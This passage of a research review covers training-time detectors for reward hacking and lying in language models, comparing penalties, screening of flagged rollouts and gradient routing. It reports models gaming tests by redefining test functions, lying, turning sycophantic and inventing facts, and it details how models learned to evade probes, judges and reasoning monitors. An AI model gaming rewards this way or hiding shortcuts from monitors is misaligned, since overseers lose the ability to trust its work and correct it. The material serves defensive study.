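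The training algorithm made a large difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of answers without having the model write new ones. DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall, and the rate rose gradually as recall fell. At 82% recall, 15% of the answers were lies. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. Under GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each question and learns which receive the highest reward. DPO has only one pair per question to learn from, so it mostly learns how often labelers prefer lies, not which lies they miss.

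The strength of the constraint toward the original model also mattered. GRPO usually subtracts a second penalty from the reward, *β* times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Here the reference was a version of Llama fine-tuned on the answers the simulated labelers had chosen, and it seldom lied. At a recall of about 68%, strengthening the constraint brought the share of lies toward zero. When *β* was below 0.05, half the default, about 90% of the answers were lies the detector missed. At 91% recall, the constraint's strength mattered much less.

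The policy may have been honest at high recall partly because the data contained too few uncaught lies for the reward model to learn which lies would escape detection. To test this, the researchers trained another reward model directly on the true values of the answers. In this test, the policy became honest only when recall was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so they may need better detectors. But lie detectors also improve with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. Cundy and Gleave recommend a strong constraint, an algorithm with little exploration, and a detector with recall above 90%.

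The researchers also tried an ordinary reward penalty, in which a flag set the reward to −1 even if the answer was true. Most policies were honest at recalls of 80% to 90%, but above 90%, where false alarms became common, deception increased again. The deterrence condition does not predict this, since *R* − *F* is still large at those recalls. The researchers suspect that the false alarms gave the reward model more information about the detector. These results are preliminary, and a single policy at 95% recall stood out, so it isn't clear how large the effect is.

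After the policy trained against the 57% detector, most of its lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave therefore advise developers to keep a separate monitor that is not used in training.

The 70% figure comes from one dataset, in which every question had a tempting lie that the labelers preferred. The researchers expect the threshold to differ elsewhere.

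### Pushing the behavior down

Penalties have the benefit of using flagged rollouts to teach the model what not to do, while screening leaves them out. In the group of four from the introduction, a penalty of 3.0 on the flagged hack also raises the honest solution's advantage to +1.7, compared with +1.4 under screening. Penalties are most useful when a model already misbehaves often, since a gate blocks reinforcement of the behavior without directly training against it. But a detector's mistakes also do more damage with a penalty. If the detector flags the honest solution and misses the hack, the hack gets the +1.7 advantage.

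Wu and Tang substantially reduced hacking with Advantage Modification, which penalizes each rollout according to its score on a direction for taking shortcuts. They computed the direction as a difference of means from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding, so the method needs no labeled examples of hacking. In one pair, the first sentence is a proposal to close support tickets without fixing the problems because the metric counts closures, and the second is a proposal to fix the problems. The direction still separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style were close to chance.

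Within each group, the method converts the scores to *z*, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. Rollouts with a negative *z* keep their reward, so the model earns nothing extra by making a low score even lower. For the others, there are two versions of the penalty:

additive: *r*′ = *r* − *αz*

multiplicative: *r*′ = *r* × (1 − *α*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)).

GRPO then computes the advantages from the new rewards. The deterrence condition helps explain which settings worked. For example, a hack might earn 3.5 and score one standard deviation above its group's average, while an honest failure with a below-average score keeps its reward of 0.5.

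| Penalty | Hack's reward after the penalty | Hack rate of Phi-4-mini after training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, *α* = 1 | 0.9 | 84.0% |
| Additive, *α* = 2 | 1.5 | 64.8% |
| Multiplicative, *α* = 2 | −1.6 | 24.9% |

Hacking became uncommon only in the last row, which is also the only row where the hack earns less than the honest failure. At *α* = 2, the multiplicative penalty makes the reward negative for every rollout with an above-average score, although Wu and Tang describe it as a discount. Raising *α* further brought little improvement.

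The researchers compared the method with two other uses of a detector during training. One deleted the shortcut direction from the activations while the model generated rollouts. The other penalized rollouts that a language-model judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, flagged as attempts to exploit the evaluator. The researchers measured hacking with the loophole open and problem-solving with it closed.

| Training with the loophole | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
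|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction deleted | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Using the direction as a penalty reduced hacking much more than deleting it did, which fits the argument that a direction too weak to remove a behavior can still be good enough to sort rollouts. The penalized models also recovered most of the coding ability they had lost through hacking. After training without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the problems and Llama solved 6.8%. Adding the penalty to that training did little harm, leaving Phi-4-mini at 15.0% and Llama at 6.8%.

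Wu and Tang chose *α* by testing several values on Phi-4-mini, so that model's result may look slightly better than it should. But the same value also worked on Llama and on two newer models, lowering the hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

These results are more encouraging than those of the lie-detector study, even though the constraint keeping the model close to the original was weak. One likely reason is that hacking here always meant rewriting the tests, whereas a model could write many different lies. Training also lasted only 200 steps. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the directions before and after, but they checked this on models trained without the penalty. The check therefore does not show that the direction would stay accurate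 over a longer run in which the model gets more reward by scoring low on it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts. If a penalty depends on that text, the model can change what it writes to avoid the penalty and still take the shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence of this, in a passage that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analyzed a small run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%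 to 36.4%.

A monitor that relied on such mentions could therefore have had a recall of at most 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end, and would have become less accurate while the behavior became more common. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that training on the reasoning caused the change, although the comparison involves only two runs.

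Cundy and Gleave report that Baker and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2025 when they penalized reasoning that revealed a plan to hack. The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. A developer who leaves the reasoning out of the reward can still use it to measure how often the model cheats, even in a run that uses a different detector to penalize cheating.

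## Does dropping flagged rollouts work as well as penalizing them?

Dropping flagged rollouts should do less harm than penalizing them when the detector flags honest ones by mistake, but it may also do too little to stop hacking. In experiments that tried both on the same model, penalties looked better at first, but a larger study found that which works better depends on the detector.

### A group of eight rollouts

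Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem, of which three are hacks, two are correct answers, and three are failures. The detector flags two of the hacks. Hacks and correct answers get a reward of 1, and failures get 0. For simplicity, each rollout's advantage here is its reward minus the group's mean.

With no detector, the mean reward is 5/8. Screening removes the two flagged hacks, and three of the remaining six rollouts have a reward of 1, so the mean is 1/2. A penalty of 1 lowers the reward of the flagged hacks to 0 but leaves them in the group, so the mean is 3/8.

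| Rollouts | Advantage with no detector | With screening | With a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flagged hacks | +0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
| One missed hack | +0.375 | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Two correct answers | +0.375 | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Three failures | −0.625 | −0.5 | −0.375 |

Dropping and penalizing flagged rollouts both reinforce the hack the detector missed more than ordinary training does, because they lower the group's mean reward. Only the penalty makes the flagged hacks less likely.

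This matters most when the hacks have a lot in common. If all three redefine run_tests(), the update changes the probability of redefining it roughly in proportion to the sum of their advantages. That sum is +1.125 with no detector, +0.5 with screening and −0.125 with the penalty. In this group, screening slows the growth of hacking and the penalty slightly reverses it. A penalty of 2 would lower the sum to −1.375.

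But a penalty also teaches evasion more strongly. Suppose the detector missed the third hack because it contained a reassuring comment. That hack's advantage exceeds that of the flagged hacks by 0.5 with screening and by 1 with the penalty, so the penalty pushes the model toward such comments about twice as hard.

False alarms can have a similar effect even when the model isn't hacking. Suppose all eight attempts are honest failures and the detector flags two of them. With screening, the other six have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of 1, the two flagged failures have an advantage of −0.75 and the others +0.25, so the model can only learn how to get a lower score from the detector.

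Developers use penalties of this size. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a model-based judge examined coding submissions that had passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero reward.

### The first benchmark

Wong and colleagues have compared screening with penalties more than once. For a benchmark in December 2025, they trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps in the coding environment where the model can redefine run_tests(). Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After training with no intervention, it hacked in 79% of them, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still redefined the test function.

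The researchers used four kinds of detector:

- perfect labels, based on the real tests
- the same labels with some flipped at random, for an accuracy of 90% or 70%
- a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.99, trained on examples of hacking
- a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5

The experiments used each detector both as a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution and as a screen that dropped flagged rollouts, with three training runs per setting.

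| Detector | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking | Hacking took over in one run of three |
| Judge | No run ended above 20% hacking | Hacking took over in two runs of three |

Penalties also reduced hacking more than screening did when the labels had random errors. Across all the detectors, hacking ended above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

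Screening preserved coding ability better than penalizing did. At the same detector accuracy, screened models' solve rate was 2.3 percentage points higher than that of penalized models (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The researchers think this is because a penalty applies to the whole rollout, so a false alarm teaches the model to avoid harmless code. With perfect labels, both methods produced models that coded better than those trained without the loophole. The researchers didn't expect this, and they speculate that something like attempted hacking may occur even without a loophole.

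The researchers attribute the 0.9% hack rate under perfect screening to failed hacking attempts, which still updated the model. Penalties did not have this problem, perhaps because penalizing a successful hack also discourages whatever that hack has in common with failed attempts.

Screening with an imperfect detector can also fail by removing so many rollouts that missed hacks make up most of what's left. In one run, the probe came to flag more than half of the rollouts, and the hacks it missed made up most of each update. In another, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was much less accurate. The judge flagged nearly everything, so a few missed hacks were enough to dominate training. This kind of failure occurred in only one or two runs, so it's hard to know how common it is.

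*Countdown-Code* provides separate evidence that penalties work when the detector is reliable, though it did not test screening during reinforcement learning. Its 7-billion-parameter model had already seen some hacking in its fine-tuning data. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure 0, and a hack between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the penalty. Hacking fell below 20% at every penalty size, and the model kept improving at the real task. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned more than a failure, so the penalties could work only because the model could solve many of the puzzles honestly. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data beforehand worked better still: hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

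### Why did a less accurate detector do better?

In the December benchmark, the probe was only 80% accurate during training, but none of the runs that used it as a penalty ended up hacking. With randomly corrupted labels that were 90% accurate, the same penalty left an average hacking rate of 15%, and one of the three runs learned to hack. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking, but they did not test this.

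Another possible reason is that accuracy doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. While hacks are rare, a detector that catches all of them but also flags a fifth of honest rollouts is 80% accurate. It costs the model some useful learning, but hacking never pays. The corrupted labels miss a tenth of the hacks. In the run that broke out, a hack therefore earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

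compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 instead of 3.0 would have lowered the 0.8 to −0.1. By the deterrence condition, the original penalty was large enough only on problems that the model could solve more than 20% of the time.

The judge's results fit this explanation. It was about 50% accurate during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalizing the rollouts it flagged kept hacking down but hurt coding ability considerably.

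Across all runs, models trained with more accurate detectors were better at coding, but detector accuracy had no significant relationship with hacking. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or 40% to 60%, and each setting had three runs, so one unlucky run could change a setting's result a lot.

### A harder test

A 2026 workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical environment and reported that the best interventions matched training without a loophole. Wong and colleagues' November 2026 study was much larger, with ten runs per setting and three environments, and it doubled the length of the coding runs to 400 steps.

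In the medical environment, the model answers patients' questions, each ending with a suggested diagnosis or belief that is wrong half the time. One patient asks about habits that damage teeth and, in the misleading version, suggests that smoking strengthens the gums. The hack is sycophancy, even though the reward for agreeing with the patient's wrong answer is only 0.5, compared with 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer.

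In the third environment, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward depends on how many facts the biography contains, what share of them Wikipedia supports and how good the writing is. The loophole is that the number of facts counts double. When trained without a detector, the model learned to invent facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the supported share fell from 23% to 11%.

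The detectors in the new study also had less information. In December, the judge's prompt listed overwriting the evaluation function as an example of hacking, while the new judge, Qwen3 235B, received only a general description of reward hacking. The December probe was trained on actual hacks, while the new coding probe was trained on datasets about deception and related behavior. The new probe's AUROC on coding answers was 0.84, about the same as the detector's in the running case.

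The researchers set each detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on validation data. The probe's validation data came from the deception datasets, and its threshold did not transfer well to coding answers, where the false positive rate was 9.6% and recall was 51%. A threshold meant to give a 10% false positive rate gave about 40%.

With these detectors, most of the penalized runs still ended up hacking. Randomly corrupted labels with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the probe and the judge, even when they were no more accurate. This is the opposite of the December result, in which a probe beat more accurate random labels. The difference probably comes from how the researchers trained the probes, although the new runs were also longer.

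Random errors are less dangerous than a real detector's errors. If the detector had missed the one hack in the group of eight at random, nothing would distinguish that hack from the flagged ones, so the penalty's overall effect would be to discourage hacking.

Perfect screening also did worse in the longer runs, where, as noted earlier, hacking took over in four of ten.

### How the models got past the detectors

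Using the probe for a simple penalty on the reward was enough to make the model evade it, in two stages. The model first learned to write hacks that the probe would have missed even when reading the original model's activations. Once hacking was common, the model's activations also changed, so that the same text scored lower than it would have before training, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

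A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs did much better. Used as a penalty, it prevented hacking when the researchers repeated those three runs with the data in the same order, and the activations did not shift. It also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but the scores drifted down by 0.32, which a developer looking only at the hack rate would have missed.

In one run with a loose threshold, the probe at first flagged about 60% of rollouts. All of these were false alarms, since the model never hacked. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing, but its recall on known hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. The penalty had made the detector worse even though there was no hacking to detect, much as in the group of eight honest failures.

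Models trained against the judge explained themselves more. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% in runs with the judge, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge's prompt had warned it not to trust such explanations. Each of these features had a tiny correlation with the judge's errors, though, so they may explain only a small part of the evasion.

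More capable judges remained more effective during training, though their accuracy beforehand did little to predict this. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were 86% and 85% accurate on the validation data, but the model solved 12.7% of the test problems after training with a penalty from Qwen and 19.4% after training with one from GLM. Letting the judges reason before they answered helped Qwen but made GLM less accurate. Checking the result with a different judge may not help much. In three runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them.

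### Weak and strong signals

Wong and colleagues then compared three ways of using the same detectors in the coding environment: a progressive penalty, which grows with the detector's score; a thresholded penalty, which is the same for every flagged rollout; and screening. Screened rollouts still counted toward the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

The researchers varied the penalty's weight and the detector's threshold, and compared the penalties by their size relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. Stronger penalties left fewer runs hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but caused more drift in the probe's scores (−0.24). Light penalties often failed without any evasion, because hacking still increased the total reward.

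The strongest setting was a progressive penalty with twice the usual weight. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and wrote short, useless programs that the probe scored as harmless, including one that just returned its input. A progressive penalty gives nearly every rollout a slightly different reward, so even a group in which every rollout fails can teach the model to lower its probe score. At this weight, the average penalty was almost as large as the reward for a correct solution.

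Screening with a probe caused no drift. The model still learned to hack, but only in ways that the probe would have missed from the start. With the judge, screening had no advantage over a penalty, because the judge reads only the text and doesn't rely on activations that training could shift.

The researchers therefore recommend screening when the detector is a probe, although penalties had looked better at preventing hacking on the first benchmark. They also recommend looser thresholds, which cause more false alarms but also catch many of the failed attempts that perfect labels let through.

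Training on easier problems helped with or without a detector. When the model could solve 49% of the problems at the start instead of 20%, the share of unmonitored runs in which it hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

### Medical advice and biographies

The researchers used these lessons to redesign the detectors for the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge and switched the probes from penalties to screening.

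The table shows how well the probes did on examples from each environment before training. The last column gives the result of the earlier formula, (1 − *R*)/(1 − *F*). A lower number means screening leaves fewer hacks per honest response.

| Probe | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Hacks per honest response, relative to no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, original threshold | 0.65 | 18% | 10% | 0.92 |
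| Medical, lower threshold | 0.65 | 75% | 48% | 0.48 |
| Biography, original threshold | 0.68 | 62% | 27% | 0.52 |
| Biography, lower threshold | 0.68 | 68% | 32% | 0.47 |

In the medical environment, the original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The redesigned version lowered it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and reduced medical accuracy by only 1.2 points. It did this even though the probe was not much better than chance and flagged nearly half of the honest responses. Easier questions, the lower threshold and the switch to screening all contributed to the result.

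Screening reduced hacking by only 9 points for biographies, although the numbers in the table imply it should have worked about equally well there. A penalty would have done slightly better. The probe had 68% recall on its training data but caught only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged during reinforcement learning. If its false positive rate stayed at 32%, it was no better than flagging biographies at random.

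The redesigned judges lowered sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of medical accuracy, and lowered hacking in the biographies by 86.2 points. An abstract for an earlier version of the study reported that redesigned detectors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, Wong and colleagues claim only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training. They also write that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. All these results come from one small model.

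The medical probe is the best evidence here that a weak detector can gate updates, but the other results give the claim less support. In the coding environment, screening did not prevent hacking better than a penalty did, and a detector's accuracy before training did not predict how well either would work. Screening's clearest advantage was that it kept the probe from getting worse. But it still lets every missed hack update the whole model. Ward and colleagues found that when the detector had a blind spot, models trained with either filtering or penalties ended up hacking almost entirely in ways the detector couldn't catch. To do better with the same detector, a gate would have to limit how missed hacks change the part of the model that the developer keeps.

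## What changes when flagged updates go to removable parameters?

Unlike screening, routing trains a removable part of the model on the flagged examples. This part is meant to absorb much of what the examples the detector misses would otherwise teach the parameters that the developer keeps.

### The first experiments

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Training computes a gradient by working backward from the loss through every connection in the network. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient signal on each connection by a weight that the developer chooses for each example. If every weight is 1, training proceeds as usual. A weight of 0 stops the example from changing anything through that connection. The weights apply only during the backward pass, so the model's output on the example stays the same.

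In a small demonstration, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew them. During training, the digits 0 to 4 shaped only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 shaped only the other 16. A second network, given only the last 16 numbers, learned to redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Removing digits from the training data without routing would not have achieved this, because a network trained on only half of the digits still encodes the other half well.

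The researchers then trained a 28-million-parameter language model on children's stories and treated the fifth that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. They added neurons to the model, routed updates from selected words in the flagged stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. A few steps of training on other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion. With every forest story labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data best resisted relearning when the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 forest stories. With only some labeled, routing removed more of the unwanted ability than filtering did, before and after that fine-tuning. Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

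A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the chosen neurons at first hurt predictions on ordinary web text at least as much as on virology papers. After a short repair and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed terms out of the calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the deletion had affected more than the model's predictions of those terms.

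### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of every layer as removable. In their main experiments, the removable part of each layer was 1 of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 units that process each token separately. The developer sorts the training data into three groups.

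| Group | How the model runs on it | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as bad | Normally | Removable parameters only |
| Trusted as good | With the removable parameters set to zero | Kept parameters only |
| Unlabeled | Normally | Both |

The unlabeled group holds every example the detector can't classify confidently, including most of the bad examples it misses. Training on the trusted group teaches the model to work without the removable parameters, so its performance doesn't collapse when the developer permanently sets them to zero at the end.

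SGTM also differs from the 2024 version in where it blocks the gradient. Take two kept parameters in a row, with *a* = *w*₁*x* and *y* = *w*₂*a*, and let *e* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*. Backpropagation then gives

- gradient for *w*₂: *e* × *a*
- gradient for *a*: *e* × *w*₂
- gradient for *w*₁: *e* × *w*₂ × *x*
- signal to earlier layers: *e* × *w*₂ × *w*₁.

Cloud and colleagues set the gradient for the activation *a* to zero. This stops *w*₁ from changing, but a flagged example still changes *w*₂, because the gradient for *w*₂ doesn't depend on the gradient for *a*. Zeroing the gradient for *a* also cuts off the signal to earlier layers, which distorts the updates to any removable parameters there. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for *w*₁ and *w*₂, so neither parameter changes and the earlier layers still get the correct signal.

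The choice greatly affected efficiency. When Shilov and colleagues tried the older version on Wikipedia articles, the finished model was about as good as a model trained on filtered data was a fifth of the way through training.

### Why might missed examples teach the kept part less?

A simple model shows how the removable parameters could protect the kept ones. Suppose the strength of a behavior is *k* + *r*, where *k* comes from the kept parameters and *r* from the removable ones. Both start at 0, and the loss on a bad example is ½(1 − *k* − *r*)². Each bad example raises whichever of *k* and *r* it updates, in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − *k* − *r*. Under routing, every bad example raises *r*, but only the missed ones, 56% in the running case, raise *k*. After enough training the error is zero, and the developer deletes *r*.

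| Training method | Behavior left in the kept part (*k*) |
|---|---|
| Screening | 1 |
| Routing, both parts learn equally fast | 0.36 |
| Routing, the removable part learns ten times as fast | 0.05 |
| Routing, but with the removable part switched off on missed examples | 1 |

Under screening, the missed examples keep producing updates until *k* reaches 1. Routing lets the removable parameters reduce some of the error that would otherwise have trained the kept parameters.

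Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as a hypothesis with three steps. Routing some of the data creates features in the removable part that are also useful for examples beyond the routed ones. Those features then help the model predict related examples that nobody flagged. Because the predictions are already good, the model doesn't learn the same features elsewhere.

The last row of the table matches DEMix, which failed in the forest-story experiment. DEMix gives each subject its own module and runs only one module at a time, so it did not use the forest module to predict unlabeled forest stories. Unless every forest story was labeled, the model was better at forest stories after that module was deleted.

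In the small model, flagged and missed examples teach exactly the same thing. Absorption would be more useful if it extended to related material, and one experiment suggests it can. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model while routing only the word "California" to a single coordinate of its activations. After training, the other words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida".

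### Evidence from gradients and representations

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted material. They gave the trained model new stories, turned off all masking, and measured the length of each story's gradient separately for the removable and kept parameters. They divided each length by the size of its parameter group, since the two groups differ greatly in size.

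By this measure, Spanish stories changed the removable part more than the kept part, and English stories did the reverse. The removable part also received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. Absorption predicts this, but the kept part received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English. If only size mattered, the kept part should have learned a good deal from unlabeled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they did not measure it.

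The test has other gaps. The model had trained with perfect labels, so the removable part had learned from all the Spanish data. A weaker detector might not produce such a specialized part. The gradients came from a finished model, while most of the learning that absorption is meant to redirect happens earlier. And a change that is large relative to a very small group of parameters can still be a small share of the total change.

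Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) also offer indirect evidence in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on Wikipedia, using SGTM to isolate biology in anywhere from none to all of the training steps. The more steps used SGTM, the further the models' internal representations of biology articles moved from those of other articles. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from unrelated ones, about a quarter to a third as far, although training had treated these two groups the same way. The researchers suspect absorption, because the medicine, chemistry and environment articles contain unlabeled biology. They did not delete the removable parameters, so the result doesn't show where the models stored this knowledge.

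The separation also helped unlearning methods applied afterward, which did less damage to other knowledge in the models with more masking. For the same amount of forgetting, RMU did about a quarter as much damage as in the model trained without masking.

### How much leaks into the kept part?

Shilov and colleagues define leakage as

leakage = (unwanted tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unwanted tokens the detector missed).

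They measured it on the bilingual stories, using models with 8 million to 64 million parameters. The largest model trained on 1.2 billion tokens, of which 718 million were Spanish. To imitate a detector's misses, they moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled group. They also trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find how much Spanish it takes to reach a given loss.

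With 20% of the Spanish stories unlabeled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After its removable parameters were deleted, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.007. A model trained on filtered data has a leakage of 1 by definition, because it learns as much from the missed tokens as it would in ordinary training.

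In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Smaller models leaked more at every level. The removable part had the same number of heads and units in each model, so it made up a smaller share of the larger models, yet it worked better there. If that trend continued, routing would tolerate more missed examples as models grew, whereas the backdoor experiments suggest that filtering may have to become more accurate.

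Leakage also gives a way to compare detectors across the two methods. A router with recall *R* and leakage *ℓ* exposes the kept part to as much unwanted learning as a filter with a recall of

1 − *ℓ*(1 − *R*).

Suppose leakage in the running case were 0.02. The 56 missed examples would then teach the kept parameters about as much as 1.1 examples would in ordinary training. A filter would need 98.9% recall to do as well, while the router's detector has 44%.

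Leakage in the running case could easily be higher than 0.02. The detector misses 56% of bad examples, which is outside the range where leakage stayed that low, and 44 flagged examples may be too few to train a removable part. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, while bad and good rollouts in a coding task have far more in common.

The leakage measurement may be too favorable. Deleting parameters can make a model overconfident in wrong predictions, which raises its loss without removing any knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons by adjusting the model's output probabilities after deletion, but they left the correction out when measuring leakage, to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. The model may therefore have kept some of the Spanish it seemed to have lost.

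### How accurate does the detector have to be?

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtering across the full range of recall and false positive rates. They reused the bilingual stories and assigned labels at random to simulate each detector. Spanish stories that the detector missed went into the unlabeled group. English stories that it flagged by mistake updated only the removable parameters under SGTM and were discarded under filtering. The kept parameters therefore learned nothing from those English stories under either method.

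SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings, and filtering matched it only at perfect recall. SGTM's advantage was largest at recalls between 0.4 and 0.8. The running detector's recall is within that range at two of its three thresholds (44% and 74%) and below it at the third (20%).

Filtering usually left the model better at English. This advantage was greatest when the detector had high recall and few false alarms, and it shrank as the detector got worse. When the detector missed 1% of the Spanish stories, the SGTM model forgot Spanish almost as thoroughly as a perfectly filtered one, but its English was only about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of training. A developer with an excellent detector might reasonably prefer to filter.

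In the sweep, the trusted group was always a correctly labeled tenth of the English stories, however poor the simulated detector was. A real detector may not provide such a clean group. The model trains on that group with the removable part switched off, so that part can't absorb a bad example, as in the last row of the table for the small model. The example then changes the kept parameters as much as it would in ordinary training.

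If the developer in the running case picks a random tenth of the 911 unflagged examples as the trusted group, it will contain 5.6 of the 56 missed bad examples on average. The kept part then learns the equivalent of 6.6 bad examples instead of 1.1, with 5.6 coming from the trusted group and the rest from leakage of 0.02 on the other 50.

Choosing the examples with the lowest scores works much better. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, the 91 lowest-scoring examples contain only about 0.3 bad ones on average, and the total falls to about 1.4. A detector with modest recall can supply a fairly clean trusted group because it only has to be right about the examples it scores lowest. This fails if the detector consistently misses some kind of bad example, since those examples may get some of the lowest scores.

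### Biology in Wikipedia

A more realistic experiment used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They added no artificial errors to the labels, but many articles on other subjects contain some biology. The trusted group was a random tenth of the articles not labeled as biology, so it presumably contained some too.

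The experiment compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models used the same amount of training compute, so those with filtered data trained on more text about other subjects. The table converts each model's loss into the share of the full training run's compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

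| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (lower is better) | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Related subjects | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| General knowledge | 95% | 110% | 115% |

SGTM removed the most biology while keeping more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strict filter did. It also lost some general knowledge, equivalent to losing about 5% to 6% of the training compute. That is a lot of compute for a large model, and SGTM trailed the filtered models by even more. But at any given level of general ability, SGTM removed more biology than either filter. Repeating the experiment with articles about the military and warfare gave similar results.

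An average loss can be misleading if a few very badly predicted tokens account for most of it. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that SGTM had made the model moderately worse on a wide range of biology tokens.

Even before the removable part was deleted, the model did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, probably because so few parameters had been free to learn from biology articles. This doesn't fit well with absorption, which depends on the removable part predicting unwanted text well enough to leave little error. In these runs, the kept part may have learned so little biology partly because unlabeled biology was scarce.

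A looser version gave the removable part more units and let biology data update some shared parameters. Before deletion, it performed as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute. After deletion, that figure fell to 12%. This version would suit a developer who wants to offer the full model to vetted users and the reduced one to everyone else, though the reduced model keeps more biology knowledge than under the stricter version.

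### Does the knowledge come back?

Further training quickly restores the knowledge that RMU hides, so Shilov and colleagues tested whether the same is true of SGTM. They fine-tuned each Wikipedia model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
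| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

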